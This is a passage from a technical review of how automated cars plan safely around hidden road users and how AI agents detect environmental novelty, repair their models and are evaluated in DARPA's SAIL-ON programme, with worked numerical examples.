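to stop. A parked van ahead hides part of the pavement. Let d be the distance to the nearest point on the car's path that a hidden pedestrian could reach before the car has stopped. The car's speed v must then satisfy

0.5v + v²/12 ≤ d

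If d is 10 m, the highest permissible speed is −3 + √129, or about 8.4 m/s. A car going 10 m/s would travel 5 m before braking and hit the pedestrian at √(10² − 2 × 6 × 5) ≈ 6.3 m/s.

| Distance d (m) | Highest safe speed (m/s) | Highest safe speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.8 | 46 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 30 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 19 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 10 |

d depends on the assumed walking speed. The car takes 1.9 seconds to stop from 8.4 m/s, and a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s covers 3.8 m in that time. Since the pedestrian may walk towards the car as well as across the road, d can be up to 3.8 m less than the distance to the van's corner.

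### Tests in simulation and on the road

Orzechowski and colleagues simulated three junctions with perfect perception and a sensor range of 50 m. At one of them, the car had to join a main road with a speed limit of 14 m/s, but a container hid traffic from the east until the car was about 2 m from the lane. Without phantoms, the car continued at 9 m/s for 2.1 seconds, detected an approaching vehicle, and braked too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With phantoms, it slowed before it could see the other vehicle and stopped to give way. If the road was clear, it could continue after slowing to about 2.4 m/s, from which it could stop in less than a metre.

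In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) extended the method to hidden pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles. At a simulated city junction, their program created phantoms for three vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. They also installed it in a BMW and drove a 17 km route in and near Munich four times in March 2019. Over 29,818 planning cycles, the program predicted the movements of 163,715 detected road users and 211,863 phantoms. Predicting two seconds ahead took an average of 10 milliseconds per cycle, so computing time is not a major limitation. The planner found a collision-free trajectory in all but a few situations.

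The drives are weaker evidence about hidden road users than these numbers suggest. Koschi and Althoff gave the car a rectangular field of view with no hidden areas inside it, so the program placed phantoms at the edges of the rectangle but none behind parked vans. They also computed the trajectories afterwards from the recordings, because the authorities had not yet approved automated driving on that route. In a separate test, a BMW planned and braked by itself in a car park, but it was moving at 2 m/s and the pedestrian was in view.

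### Who decides what is reasonable

Someone has to choose the limits on the phantoms' speed and acceleration. The best-known attempt to make such choices explicit is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They noted that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, so they aimed for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

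RSS formalizes five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind. Its rule for occlusion is "Be careful of areas with limited visibility". To derive a speed from this rule, a designer needs limits on what a hidden road user might do, like the walking speed in the van example.

The rule about hitting someone from behind shows how such limits enter the mathematics. A car at speed v_r follows another at speed v_f. The minimum safe distance between them is

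d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)}

where ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes by at least b_min, while the front car brakes by at most b_max. The first three terms give the distance that the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the distance that the front car travels. (If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance used for the van.) *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalized RSS in a theorem prover and proved that it prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

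If both cars drive at 10 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 9.1 m. Assuming no limit on the front car's braking means letting b_max go to infinity, which raises the distance to 15.3 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, and that traffic could not flow normally if cars drove that way. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

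Standard 2846, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a range of driving scenarios. It gives developers and regulators a common list to debate. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), the assumptions cover the movement of road users, including pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles with or without a human driver. A companion document, number 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose values for the assumptions and to check them. IEEE warns that complying with this companion does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

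### What caution costs

At Orzechowski and colleagues' T-junction, the phantoms slowed the car from 9 to 2.4 m/s even when no other vehicle was there. A street lined with parked vans could be worse, because a planner that kept assuming a pedestrian could step out 2 m ahead would hold the car to 10 km/h.

A car may also fail to move at all. For example, a car waiting at a junction might see only 20 m along a main road with a speed limit of 14 m/s. A phantom at the edge of its view, travelling 10 per cent over the limit, would arrive in 1.3 seconds. Accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², the car would have moved 1.7 m by then, which is not enough to cross a lane. If it waits at the same spot for proof that the crossing is safe, it will never leave, even if the road is empty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

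The method can also make driving unpleasant when the planner uses it only as a last check. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 15 m/s. Near the top, it could see only 15 m ahead, but it needed 25.5 m to stop from that speed. They compared three planners:

| Planner | Hidden road empty | Stationary vehicle over the crest |
|---|---|---|
| ignores what is hidden | keeps its speed | cannot stop in time |
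| checks its plan against phantoms | brakes hard, then accelerates rapidly | stops just in time |
| takes later checks into account when planning | slows early and smoothly | stops in time |

The third planner, their own, builds a tree of possible trajectories and keeps only those from which the car could still stop if something emerged. From these, it chooses the one that is best if nothing does. The gain they demonstrated is therefore a smoother ride with the same guarantee. They tested one crest in simulation and reported curves of speed and acceleration, which do not show how much time the planner would save in a city.

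### Recovering speed without losing the proof

Traffic rules are one source of tighter bounds. Koschi and Althoff's program assumes that vehicles stay below 1.2 times the speed limit, do not reverse, and keep a safe distance when they merge. In their simulated junction, an oncoming phantom may not turn left across the car's path, because the car has right of way. On one test drive, the program had no right-of-way data and had to allow for an oncoming vehicle crossing the car's lane, so the planner could not find a safe trajectory. The rules make driving practical, but the proof then covers only *legal safety*, meaning that the car does not cause an accident as long as others follow the rules as modelled.

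Remembering earlier observations can tighten the bounds without assuming better behaviour from other road users. In one of Orzechowski and colleagues' simulations, a passing vehicle blocked the view of a lane that the car had just partly seen. The planner discarded that observation and placed a phantom at the nearest hidden point. Suppose the car had seen 30 m of the lane empty one second earlier, and nothing could enter except from the far end. A vehicle limited to 12.1 m/s could not be closer than 17.9 m. After 2.5 seconds, it could have covered the whole 30 m, and the observation would no longer help.

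A planner can also learn from a road user's failure to appear. If a vehicle has been hidden behind a lorry for five seconds, with only 5 m of hidden road to move in, it must have averaged 1 m/s or less. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* uses such observations to narrow the possible positions and speeds as the car moves forward. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) explicitly tests each possible hidden vehicle, keeping it only if it can find a path that would have kept the vehicle out of sight in the earlier frames, given the map and the vehicle's limits of movement. It then searches for the most dangerous thing the remaining candidates could do.

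Creeping forward can keep the car from waiting at the junction forever. At the T-junction with the container, the car did what human drivers do, moving forward to see further along the road while staying slow enough to stop before the main lane. This works only if the car can see far enough before its front enters the lane, so a container right at the kerb might still leave it without a provably safe move.

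### Accepting a small probability instead

Other planners estimate the probability that someone is hidden and limit the risk. They can drive faster past a blank wall than past a school gate, whereas a worst-case planner treats the two alike if its map allows pedestrians to emerge at both. *Don't double it* (2026) improved learned predictions of where hidden cars, cyclists and pedestrians may be and how they may move. Earlier models often produced many candidate trajectories for the same hidden space, which increased the planner's computation.

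Althoff and Magdici argue in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that methods that predict the probability of a collision cannot prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free. This limitation matters more for a large fleet. If the chance that somebody steps out from behind a given van is one in 100,000, a fleet that passes a million vans a day will encounter such a person about ten times a day. The estimates are also hard to confirm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated if the planning software changed.

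The worst-case method still relies on a judgement about probability. A designer who assumes that pedestrians walk no faster than 2 m/s has decided that faster ones are rare enough to leave out, without stating how rare. Nyberg and colleagues' design seems a better compromise, because it uses a prediction to choose among plans that have already passed the worst-case check. A mistaken prediction can then make the ride slower or less comfortable, but safety depends on the assumed bounds.

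### What the phantoms leave out

During their test drives, Koschi and Althoff recorded how often real road users appeared to exceed the bounds. When this happened, the program raised the bound for that road user to the measured value, usually plus a small margin.

| Assumed bound | Initial value | Share for which the program raised it | Highest value it set |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian's speed | 2.0 m/s | 5.83% | 6.78 m/s |
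| pedestrian's acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 6.91% | 7.41 m/s² |
| cyclist's speed | 12.0 m/s | 0.27% | 13.48 m/s |
| vehicle's acceleration or braking | 8.0 m/s² | 0.03% | 15.14 m/s² |
| vehicle's speed as a multiple of the limit | 1.2 | 0.21% | 3.36 |

Most violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map data, but some were real. Raising a bound enlarges the area the car must avoid, which is a sensible response to somebody in view. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the software tool the method builds on, likewise drops an assumption for an individual road user who violates it. Neither response can help with a hidden runner, because the car has not observed the runner breaking any limit. In the 1.9 seconds the car in the van example takes to stop, somebody running at 6.8 m/s covers nearly 13 m, not 3.8 m, so the car could pass every check and still hit them.

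Orzechowski and colleagues place no phantom on a lane whose traffic has to give way, so their calculation does not account for a hidden driver who ignores a give-way sign.

The phantoms cover some things that nobody listed. The sets describe where an object might be, whatever it is, so the proof still holds if a dog comes out from behind the van at 2 m/s, as long as it stays within the area computed for a pedestrian. In the terms used earlier, the dog is outside the planner's vocabulary but inside its bounds, while a deer running across the road at 15 m/s is outside both. Coverage also depends on location, because Koschi and Althoff's program creates phantoms only where a mapped lane or footpath meets the edge of view. A designer can add other sources, such as doors, but a person may still come through an unmapped gap in a hedge.

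The model is also two-dimensional and assumes that nothing can appear inside the visible region without first crossing its edge. A crate falling from a bridge or a wheel bouncing over a barrier would violate this assumption.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the car detecting everything in the region it counts as visible. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area where detection is certain, and Nyberg and colleagues assume perfect perception within it. Real sensors miss things, and in Tempe the software detected a pedestrian but mispredicted her path. Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the field of view slightly and treating the strip this removes as hidden. That would help if the sensors missed a cyclist near the edge of view, but not if they missed one directly in front of the car.

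## How agents detect novelty and repair their models

During the Munich test drives, the planner raised its speed limit for any pedestrian who walked faster than it had assumed. This is a very simple repair, in which an observation contradicts a number in the model and the program changes the number. Other agents try to repair rules, objects and actions in the same way, while they are working and without help from a designer. Most of them follow a common loop:

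1. Predict what will happen next.
2. Compare the prediction with what does happen.
3. Decide whether the gap is too large to be noise.
4. Locate the part of the model that caused the wrong prediction.
5. Change that part.
6. Make a new plan with the changed model.

*A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, by Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, groups these steps into detecting, characterizing and accommodating novelty. The third step requires distinguishing novelty from ordinary uncertainty. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, by Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), treats uncertainty as a persistent feature of the environment that the model should already allow for, and novelty as a lasting change in such features. For example, the roll of a fair die is uncertain, but replacing the die with a loaded one is a novelty.

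### False alarms and delay

Suppose the loaded die shows a six half the time and each other face 10 per cent of the time. An agent checks the rolls in blocks of 12 and reports novelty if a block contains enough sixes.

| Sixes needed for an alarm | Average rolls until it detects the loaded die | Average rolls between false alarms with a fair die |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 96 |
| 5 | 15 | 330 |
| 6 | 20 | 1,500 |
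| 7 | 31 | 9,300 |
| 8 | 62 | 77,000 |

Raising the threshold from four sixes to eight makes false alarms about 800 times rarer but lengthens the detection delay nearly fivefold. The right threshold depends on how long the agent will work. Over 20,000 rolls of a fair die, a threshold of six would still cause about 13 false alarms.

Agents that use cameras face the same trade-off. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, describes a neural network that compresses each image into a short code, then rebuilds the image from it. The network is trained on images of the normal environment, so it should rebuild unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones. If the difference between an image and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold, the agent reports novelty. Goel and colleagues set their thresholds cautiously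 because a false alarm can make the agent explore when it should be working.

Some novelties need no threshold. If a six-sided die shows a seven, one roll is enough to prove that something has changed.

### The Monopoly agent

An agent that knows which number is wrong can correct it by counting. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, built an agent that plays Monopoly while evaluators secretly change the game. It infers the number of dice and of sides from the rolls. For the probability of each face it uses a *Dirichlet distribution*, which works like a set of counts, one per face, that includes some imaginary rolls to represent what the agent believed beforehand. The most probable value for face i is

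(nᵢ + mᵢ) / (N + M)

where nᵢ of the N real rolls and mᵢ of the M imaginary ones showed that face. The table gives the estimate for a six after the loaded die has shown sixes in exactly half its rolls, first with 60 imaginary rolls and then with 600, spread evenly over the faces.

| Rolls of the loaded die | Estimate with M = 60 | Estimate with M = 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 17% |
| 60 | 33% | 20% |
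| 240 | 43% | 26% |
| 600 | 47% | 33% |

Real rolls from before the swap slow the estimate just as imaginary ones do. An agent that has counted 600 rolls of the fair die would do better to discard them once it detects the change.

The agent uses these probabilities to calculate how much rent it can expect to pay and receive. Suppose an opponent's hotel stands 12 squares ahead, landing there costs $1,000, and only one of the two dice is loaded. With fair dice, the expected rent on the next roll is 1,000/36, or about $28. With the loaded die, it is 1,000 × ½ × ⅙, or about $83. After 60 rolls, an agent that started with M = 60 would calculate about $56.

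Evaluators in DARPA's novelty programme introduced one change in each 100-game trial. They counted a detection as correct only if the agent had raised no false alarm beforehand. The table shows four of their ten results, with the best rival's figure in brackets.

| Change | Trials correctly detected | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 76% (64%) |
| values such as rent, medium difficulty | 90% (90%) | 94% (69%) |
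| layout of the board, hard | 32% (20%) | 82% (68%) |
| new kinds of property or action, hard | 48% (24%) | 29% (43%) |

The agent failed to correctly detect most of the hard changes to the layout, but it won more games with these changes than with none. It reads many of the game's values from the current game state, so its calculations can adjust even if it never reports a novelty. Holder and colleagues found across the programme that how well an agent responds to novelty does not depend directly on how accurately it detects it.

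The agent did worst with hard changes that introduced new kinds of things. Its formula has terms for rents and dice probabilities but may have no term for an unfamiliar kind of property. This explanation is a guess, because the evaluators kept the changes secret. A better response was possible, since a rival reached 43 per cent.

### Locating the error: HYDRA

A surprising roll clearly concerns the die, but many surprises have several possible causes. Suppose the courier robot takes 1.25 m to stop from 1.5 m/s when its model predicts 0.75 m. The model's braking figure may be wrong, the brakes may respond late, or the robot may be moving faster than its speedometer shows. For each possible cause, the table gives the change in the relevant number that would by itself explain this stop, and the changed model's predictions for two other measurements.

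| Changed model | Stop from 1.5 m/s | Stop from 1.0 m/s | Time to drive 15 m at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 0.75 m | 0.33 m | 10.0 s |
| braking falls to 0.9 m/s² | 1.25 m | 0.56 m | 10.0 s |
| brakes respond 0.33 s late | 1.25 m | 0.67 m | 10.0 s |
| true speed is 1.29 times the reading | 1.25 m | 0.56 m | 7.7 s |

A stop from 1.0 m/s would distinguish late brakes from weak ones. The robot could not distinguish weak brakes from a faulty speedometer through stopping tests alone, however many it ran, because both faults multiply every stopping distance by the same factor. It would need a different kind of measurement, such as the time it takes to drive down a corridor of known length.

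Mohan and colleagues' system, HYDRA, searches for such changes in a much larger model. The model is written in PDDL+, a planning language that describes the agent's actions and the events and continuous processes outside its control. In a version of the game Angry Birds, for example, a bird's flight is a process and its collision with a block is an event. HYDRA monitors its observations, changes in the state and its own performance. When these differ from its predictions, it uses heuristics to search for a change to the model that restores its ability to plan. A person can understand the repair because it changes a named element of the model, such as gravity.

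Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA on Angry Birds, a three-dimensional version of CartPole, and a Minecraft task in which the agent gathers materials to make a pogo stick. HYDRA adapted to certain types of novelty after few interactions. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the repair method, also claimed quick results for "a class of novelties".

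None of HYDRA's three test domains included new actions or new goals. Mohan and colleagues also assumed that at most one novelty occurs in a trial, that it arrives between episodes, and that it then persists. They justify the limit of one by analogy with diagnosis, where two independent faults are much rarer than one. If ten parts each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, exactly one fails about 9 per cent of the time and exactly two only 0.4 per cent. But changes in a hospital are often not independent, and they may not last. A cleaner can introduce a wet floor, a bucket and a warning sign together, and all three may be gone twenty minutes later, perhaps just after a robot has adjusted its braking for the wet floor.

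HYDRA's repairs also depend on what its designers put in its model. Mohan and colleagues advise designers to represent as many relevant aspects of the environment as they can, so that novelties will affect something in the model. A courier robot whose model had a single braking figure could lower that figure, but it could not learn from this kind of repair that floors are slippery after mopping.

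### Models written as programs

To learn that rule, the robot would have to add a condition to its model. *Program synthesis*, the automatic writing of programs, makes this possible when the model is a program. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues designed Coltrane to characterize a change from few observations (*Coltrane*, 2025). It uses a probabilistic version of program synthesis and, according to Holder and colleagues, searches for minimal changes to its model that account for the novelty.

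An agent might prefer small changes to its model because each additional edit makes a repair less probable. Suppose a Monopoly agent finds that one property's rent has doubled. It could change that rent, which takes one edit, or insert a rule that doubles every rent, which takes three. If each edit has a prior probability of 1/100, the single change is 10,000 times as probable as the rule. If the agent then finds double rent on three more properties, changing all four rents individually takes four edits, and the rule is 100 times as probable as those changes.

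Even with a correct model, an agent may play badly if its strategy suits the old rules. Coltrane therefore also uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, to find new heuristics and new weights for the features it plans with. Loyall and colleagues demonstrated Coltrane on changes to Monopoly and to VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. Coltrane can represent any change that its modelling language can describe, but its synthesis cannot identify a cause that leaves no trace in its observations.

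*OPINE-World* (2026) applies program synthesis to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Its agent models the game with a program and keeps a record of everything it has observed. If the program fails to reproduce that record, the agent can write new ones until one succeeds. It then either pursues the goal or performs an experiment, carrying out only a short part of its plan before checking the program again. It stops when it finishes the game or runs out of allowed actions. A repaired program must reproduce the whole record, but several programs can do this and still predict different results for the next move.

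### When no plan exists: the architecture of Goel and colleagues

HYDRA and Coltrane repair the model and then plan with it. Goel and colleagues' architecture has a further option when planning fails, which is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Its main inputs are symbolic descriptions of the environment, camera images and the behaviour of other actors, which it compares with its predictions. The type of failure determines the response:

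| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| an action's preconditions should hold but do not | correct the facts and replan |
| an action has only some of its expected effects | record the new effects and replan |
| an action has none of its expected effects | guess new preconditions, try known actions for unknown effects, or learn a new way to perform the action |
| the planner finds no plan | explore unobserved parts of the environment; if that fails, learn to reach a state from which a plan exists |

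In their Minecraft-like world, for example, the agent needs a crafting table to make a pogo stick. If the table is missing, the agent can search other rooms, open a safe or approach other actors. If none of this produces a plan, the learner takes over. It only has to learn to reach a state from which the planner can find a way to the goal, which should take much less practice than learning to make a pogo stick from the beginning.

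An independent team tested the agent with novelties concealed from its developers, and Goel and colleagues report that it completed its tasks efficiently. Such a test provides better evidence than one in which the developers choose the novelties, although this one took place in a simulated world where actions have well-defined effects.

Goel and colleagues call the agent's repertoire of symbols and other representations "a hard limit" on the novelties it can capture. The agent can learn a new skill, but it describes where the skill starts and ends using its existing representations. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) also combines planning and learning to recover from novelties, and it too defines its planner over finite sets of known objects, predicates and actions. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) goes further by discovering new planning operators, which describe what an action requires and achieves.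 Its agent learned to use them in pick-and-place tasks with novelties.

### Learned world models

Many reinforcement learners have no list of symbols to repair. Dreamer, for example, trains a neural network to predict the results of its actions, then uses these predictions to improve its behaviour. The network learns from a store of past experience. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) points out that sampling this store uniformly can leave the model out of date when the environment changes. If the store holds 99,000 steps from before the change and 1,000 from after it, only 1 per cent of the training data describes the current environment. The Monopoly agent's old dice rolls cause the same problem.

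*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, a system that combines a neural network that chooses actions with a model made of symbolic rules. Each rule gives the range of conditions under which an action has a particular effect. When the effect occurs outside that range, WorldCloner widens it. When a rule predicts the wrong effect, WorldCloner splits the rule and adds a new one for the exception. It then retrains the neural network partly in a simulation based on the revised rules, so it needs less experience in the real environment.

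Balloch's thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), compares WorldCloner with Dreamer and with PPO, a standard learner with no model of the world. The agents had to cross a grid to reach a goal.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| a different key opens the door | Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut | WorldCloner adapted before PPO; Dreamer never found the shortcut |
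| lava becomes harmful | Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted at the same time; PPO never reached full performance |

Each average comes from only three runs, so small differences mean little, but a model of the world clearly helped in most cases. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) similarly reports that, after three controlled changes to how its games worked, agents with explicit models regained a larger share of their original score than PPO did.

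WorldCloner's rules refer to features the agent already observes, such as its location. Dreamer has no fixed list of predicates, so in principle it can learn any regularity in its observations, but it is hard to tell what it has changed.

### Adding facts: SCOPE

Language models offer another way to decide what to add. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent built around a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text. The model describes the scene in a planner's symbols and writes a plan. A conventional program checks the plan against the description, and the agent then tries it in simulation. If either step fails, the model uses the feedback to revise the plan or the description. For example, a failed attempt to pick something up may show that the object is not graspable. The process repeats until the plan succeeds or the agent reaches a set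 limit. SCOPE also stores lessons about common failures for later tasks.

Zhan and colleagues tested SCOPE in two simulated household environments, VirtualHome and ALFRED. In simple VirtualHome scenes where nothing changed unexpectedly, it completed 88 per cent of tasks, slightly fewer than the 90 per cent of NESYC, a rival that uses a classical planner. When new uses for objects and new dependencies arrived during the test, SCOPE still completed 88 per cent, while NESYC fell to 56 per cent. In complex scenes with such changes, the figures were 79 and 51 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives SCOPE's average gain over NESYC as only 11.3 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with these results.)

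In the simple scenes, SCOPE's descriptions contained about 66 per cent of the relevant facts, but a classical planner could still find a valid plan from them in 96 per cent of tasks. In VirtualHome, about 4 per cent of the facts that SCOPE added or revised were false, compared with 10 per cent without feedback from checking and execution. Testing the language model's suggestions therefore helped SCOPE, as it did HUME.

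SCOPE, by Zhan and colleagues, revises the file that lists objects, initial facts and goals, but not the separate file that defines predicates, actions and their rules. It can therefore add an object or learn that an object is not graspable, but it can represent a wet floor only if the second file already defines a predicate for it.

### Is the set of repairs a new closed world?

Boult and colleagues objected that a theory that builds novelties from a fixed set of transformations is itself a closed world. The same objection applies to agents that choose their repairs from a fixed set.

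| System | What a repair can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly agent | dice probabilities and other listed values | the formula that uses them |
| HYDRA | elements of the planning model, order of tasks | the aspects of the world that the modellers represented |
| Coltrane | rules, through small changes to a program | the modelling language |
| Goel and colleagues' agent | facts, effects and skills | the repertoire of representations |
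| WorldCloner | rules about observed features | the features |
| SCOPE | objects and facts | predicates and actions |
| *OPINE-World* | the whole program | the available actions |

A small set of edits can produce a very large number of models, which is a good answer to the objection that agents that repair their models this way can handle only a short list of surprises. If a model has ten numbers and each can take 20 values, changing one number gives 190 new models, but changing any combination gives 20¹⁰ − 1, or about ten trillion. However, all of these models contain the same ten quantities, so none can include a new condition, such as whether the floor is wet.

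Program synthesis is a stronger approach, since a few basic instructions can be combined into any rule that a computer can calculate from its inputs. It can also create new terms. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) describes an agent that invents predicates as it works. The agent adds candidate rules when it observes something unexpected, and removes rules that make false predictions. In one run in MiniHack, an environment based on the dungeon game NetHack, its prediction error fell to zero by step 20.

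The courier could invent a predicate too. It might define "slippery" as "I needed more than a metre to stop here last time", and drive slowly in any such place until it makes a normal stop there. This predicate would work almost as well as "wet", without anyone having to anticipate water. The robot still couldn't recognize a wet patch before braking on it, unless something it already observes, such as the time of day, predicted when the cleaner comes.

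So the objection applies to agents that only adjust listed values, and much less to those that can write rules and define terms. Even these agents are still limited by their sensors and actions. Their larger space of models also contains more wrong ones that fit the same evidence, as with the courier's brakes and speedometer, so an agent with few possible repairs will often find an adequate one sooner.

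### When exploring is dangerous

An agent often has to gather more evidence before it can choose a repair. The changes in Balloch's grid worlds are invisible until the agent experiences them. An agent that has been walking through safe lava will find out when it becomes harmful, but an agent that has learned to avoid harmful lava has no reason to step in after it becomes safe. This may be why Dreamer never found the shortcut. To discover such a change, an agent would have to keep testing the lava, and before the change each test ended the episode with a penalty.

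A robot that damages itself or injures somebody cannot start afresh, as a simulated agent can in its next episode. WorldCloner reduces the number of real trials by practising in simulation, but it learns the rules of the new environment from real experience. Until it has that experience, its simulation may still show harmful lava as safe.

When Goel and colleagues' agent meets a new actor, it explores by trying actions that worked on familiar ones. This could reveal a useful trader or bring the agent close to a thief, like the one in a Minecraft novelty listed by Mohan and colleagues. The agent initially limits how long it explores this way, but a thief may need only one interaction to take its materials.

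An agent can sometimes learn from a milder version of the dangerous event. The courier could test its brakes at 0.5 m/s in an empty stretch of corridor. It would stop in about 8 cm if its braking were normal and 14 cm if its deceleration had fallen to 0.9 m/s². That 6 cm difference is harder to measure than the 50 cm difference at full speed, but a few stops might establish it. The test would be misleading if the wheels slid only at higher speeds. To check for this, the robot would have to increase its speed in small steps, checking each stop before the next, and keep enough corridor clear ahead of it for a slide.

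## Measuring detection delay and recovery

A courier robot that detects a slippery floor after three stops is safer than one that needs thirty, as long as it doesn't also report dry floors as slippery. To compare agents fairly, someone other than their designers has to change the world at a known moment and keep the change secret. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, did this for agents that play games and programs that label images. It aimed to find principles for characterising novelty, build AI systems that respond appropriately to it, and evaluate those systems in several domains.

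### How a trial works

In its 2019 call for proposals, DARPA complained that researchers usually tested their methods on novelties they had created themselves. According to Holder and colleagues, SAIL-ON had ten teams design agents and six others write novelties and run evaluations, with a firewall to keep the novelties hidden from the agent teams. The interactive domains were Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and VizDoom. In the perceptual domains, programs had to recognise images or human activities. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and in a separate military one.

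Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out the protocol for a trial:

1. The agent trains on normal instances of its task, such as ordinary levels of Angry Birds.
2. The trial begins with more normal instances. The agent attempts each one once, in a fixed order, and does not know how many there will be.
3. The evaluators introduce a novelty without announcing it. Every later instance in the trial contains it.
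4. For each instance, the evaluators record the agent's score and the probability it assigns to a change having occurred. A probability above the agent's stated threshold counts as a report of novelty.
5. The evaluators reset the agent before the next trial, so it cannot use what it has learned about the novelty.

Evaluators also test a *baseline agent* on the same instances. This agent is among the best available at the normal task, but it does not look for novelty. Evaluators run many trials and vary when the change occurs.

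### Eight metrics for one set of trials

Suppose evaluators test the courier robot in a simulated hospital. Each trial has 100 deliveries, and at some point the floor becomes slippery and stays that way. The robot's performance is the share of deliveries it completes on time and without a collision. Five trials give these results:

| Trial | First delivery on the slippery floor | Robot's first report | Result | Slippery deliveries before the report |
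|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 35 | correct | 4 |
| 2 | 41 | 43 | correct | 2 |
| 3 | 51 | 57 | correct | 6 |
| 4 | 61 | 48 | false alarm | – |
| 5 | 41 | none | miss | – |

SAIL-ON used three metrics for detection. *CDT* is the share of correctly detected trials, in which the agent reports novelty after the change and never before it. For the courier it is 3/5, or 60 per cent. *FP*, for false positives, is the share of trials with at least one false alarm, here 1/5, or 20 per cent. *FN-CDT* measures detection delay as the average number of novel instances that pass before the agent's report (the false negatives), counting only correctly detected trials. For the courier it is (4 + 2 + 6)/3 = 4 deliveries.

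The other five metrics compare the agent's performance with the baseline's. Suppose the baseline robot completes 80 per cent of its deliveries before the change and 30 per cent after it, while the courier averages 60 per cent after the change. *Novelty reaction performance* (NRP) compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it:

NRP = agent after / baseline before = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75

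*Performance task improvement* (PTI) compares the two after the change:

PTI = agent after / (agent after + baseline after) = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.67

A PTI of 0.5 means that they do equally well. Evaluators calculate both over different stretches of the trial. If the courier completes 40 per cent of its deliveries in the first tenth of the period after the change and 70 per cent in the last tenth, while the baseline stays at 30 per cent, the results are:

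| Metric | Novel instances included | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONRP (overall) | all | 0.6/0.8 | 0.75 |
| INRP (initial) | first 10% | 0.4/0.8 | 0.50 |
| OPTI (overall) | all | 0.6/0.9 | 0.67 |
| IPTI (initial) | first 10% | 0.4/0.7 | 0.57 |
| APTI (asymptotic) | last 10% | 0.7/1.0 | 0.70 |

Papers from the programme use different formulas for NRP, so comparing their results requires checking which one each paper uses. In 2022, Pinto and colleagues divided the agent's performance by the sum of that performance and the baseline's earlier performance, so 0.5 meant parity. With this formula, the courier's NRP would be 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43.

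### What the averages leave out

The courier's average delay of four deliveries omits trial 5, in which it made 60 deliveries on a slippery floor without reporting anything. Counting that miss as a delay of 60 would raise the average to (4 + 2 + 6 + 60)/4 = 18. An agent that reports only blatant changes can therefore have a shorter average delay than one that also detects subtle changes, but late, so FN-CDT is hard to interpret without CDT.

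Both detection scores also depend on the agent not knowing when to expect the change. Pinto and colleagues demonstrated their measures on two Angry Birds agents, using 18 novelties with 50 trials each. Each trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 novel ones. A program that ignored the game and always reported novelty on level 21 would have detected the novelty correctly in every trial. If the number of normal levels was evenly distributed, its average delay would have been five levels. Only one of the eight delays in their published examples was shorter. The agents were not told the range, but evaluators should vary the starting point widely so that a program can't score well by reporting novelty at a fixed level.

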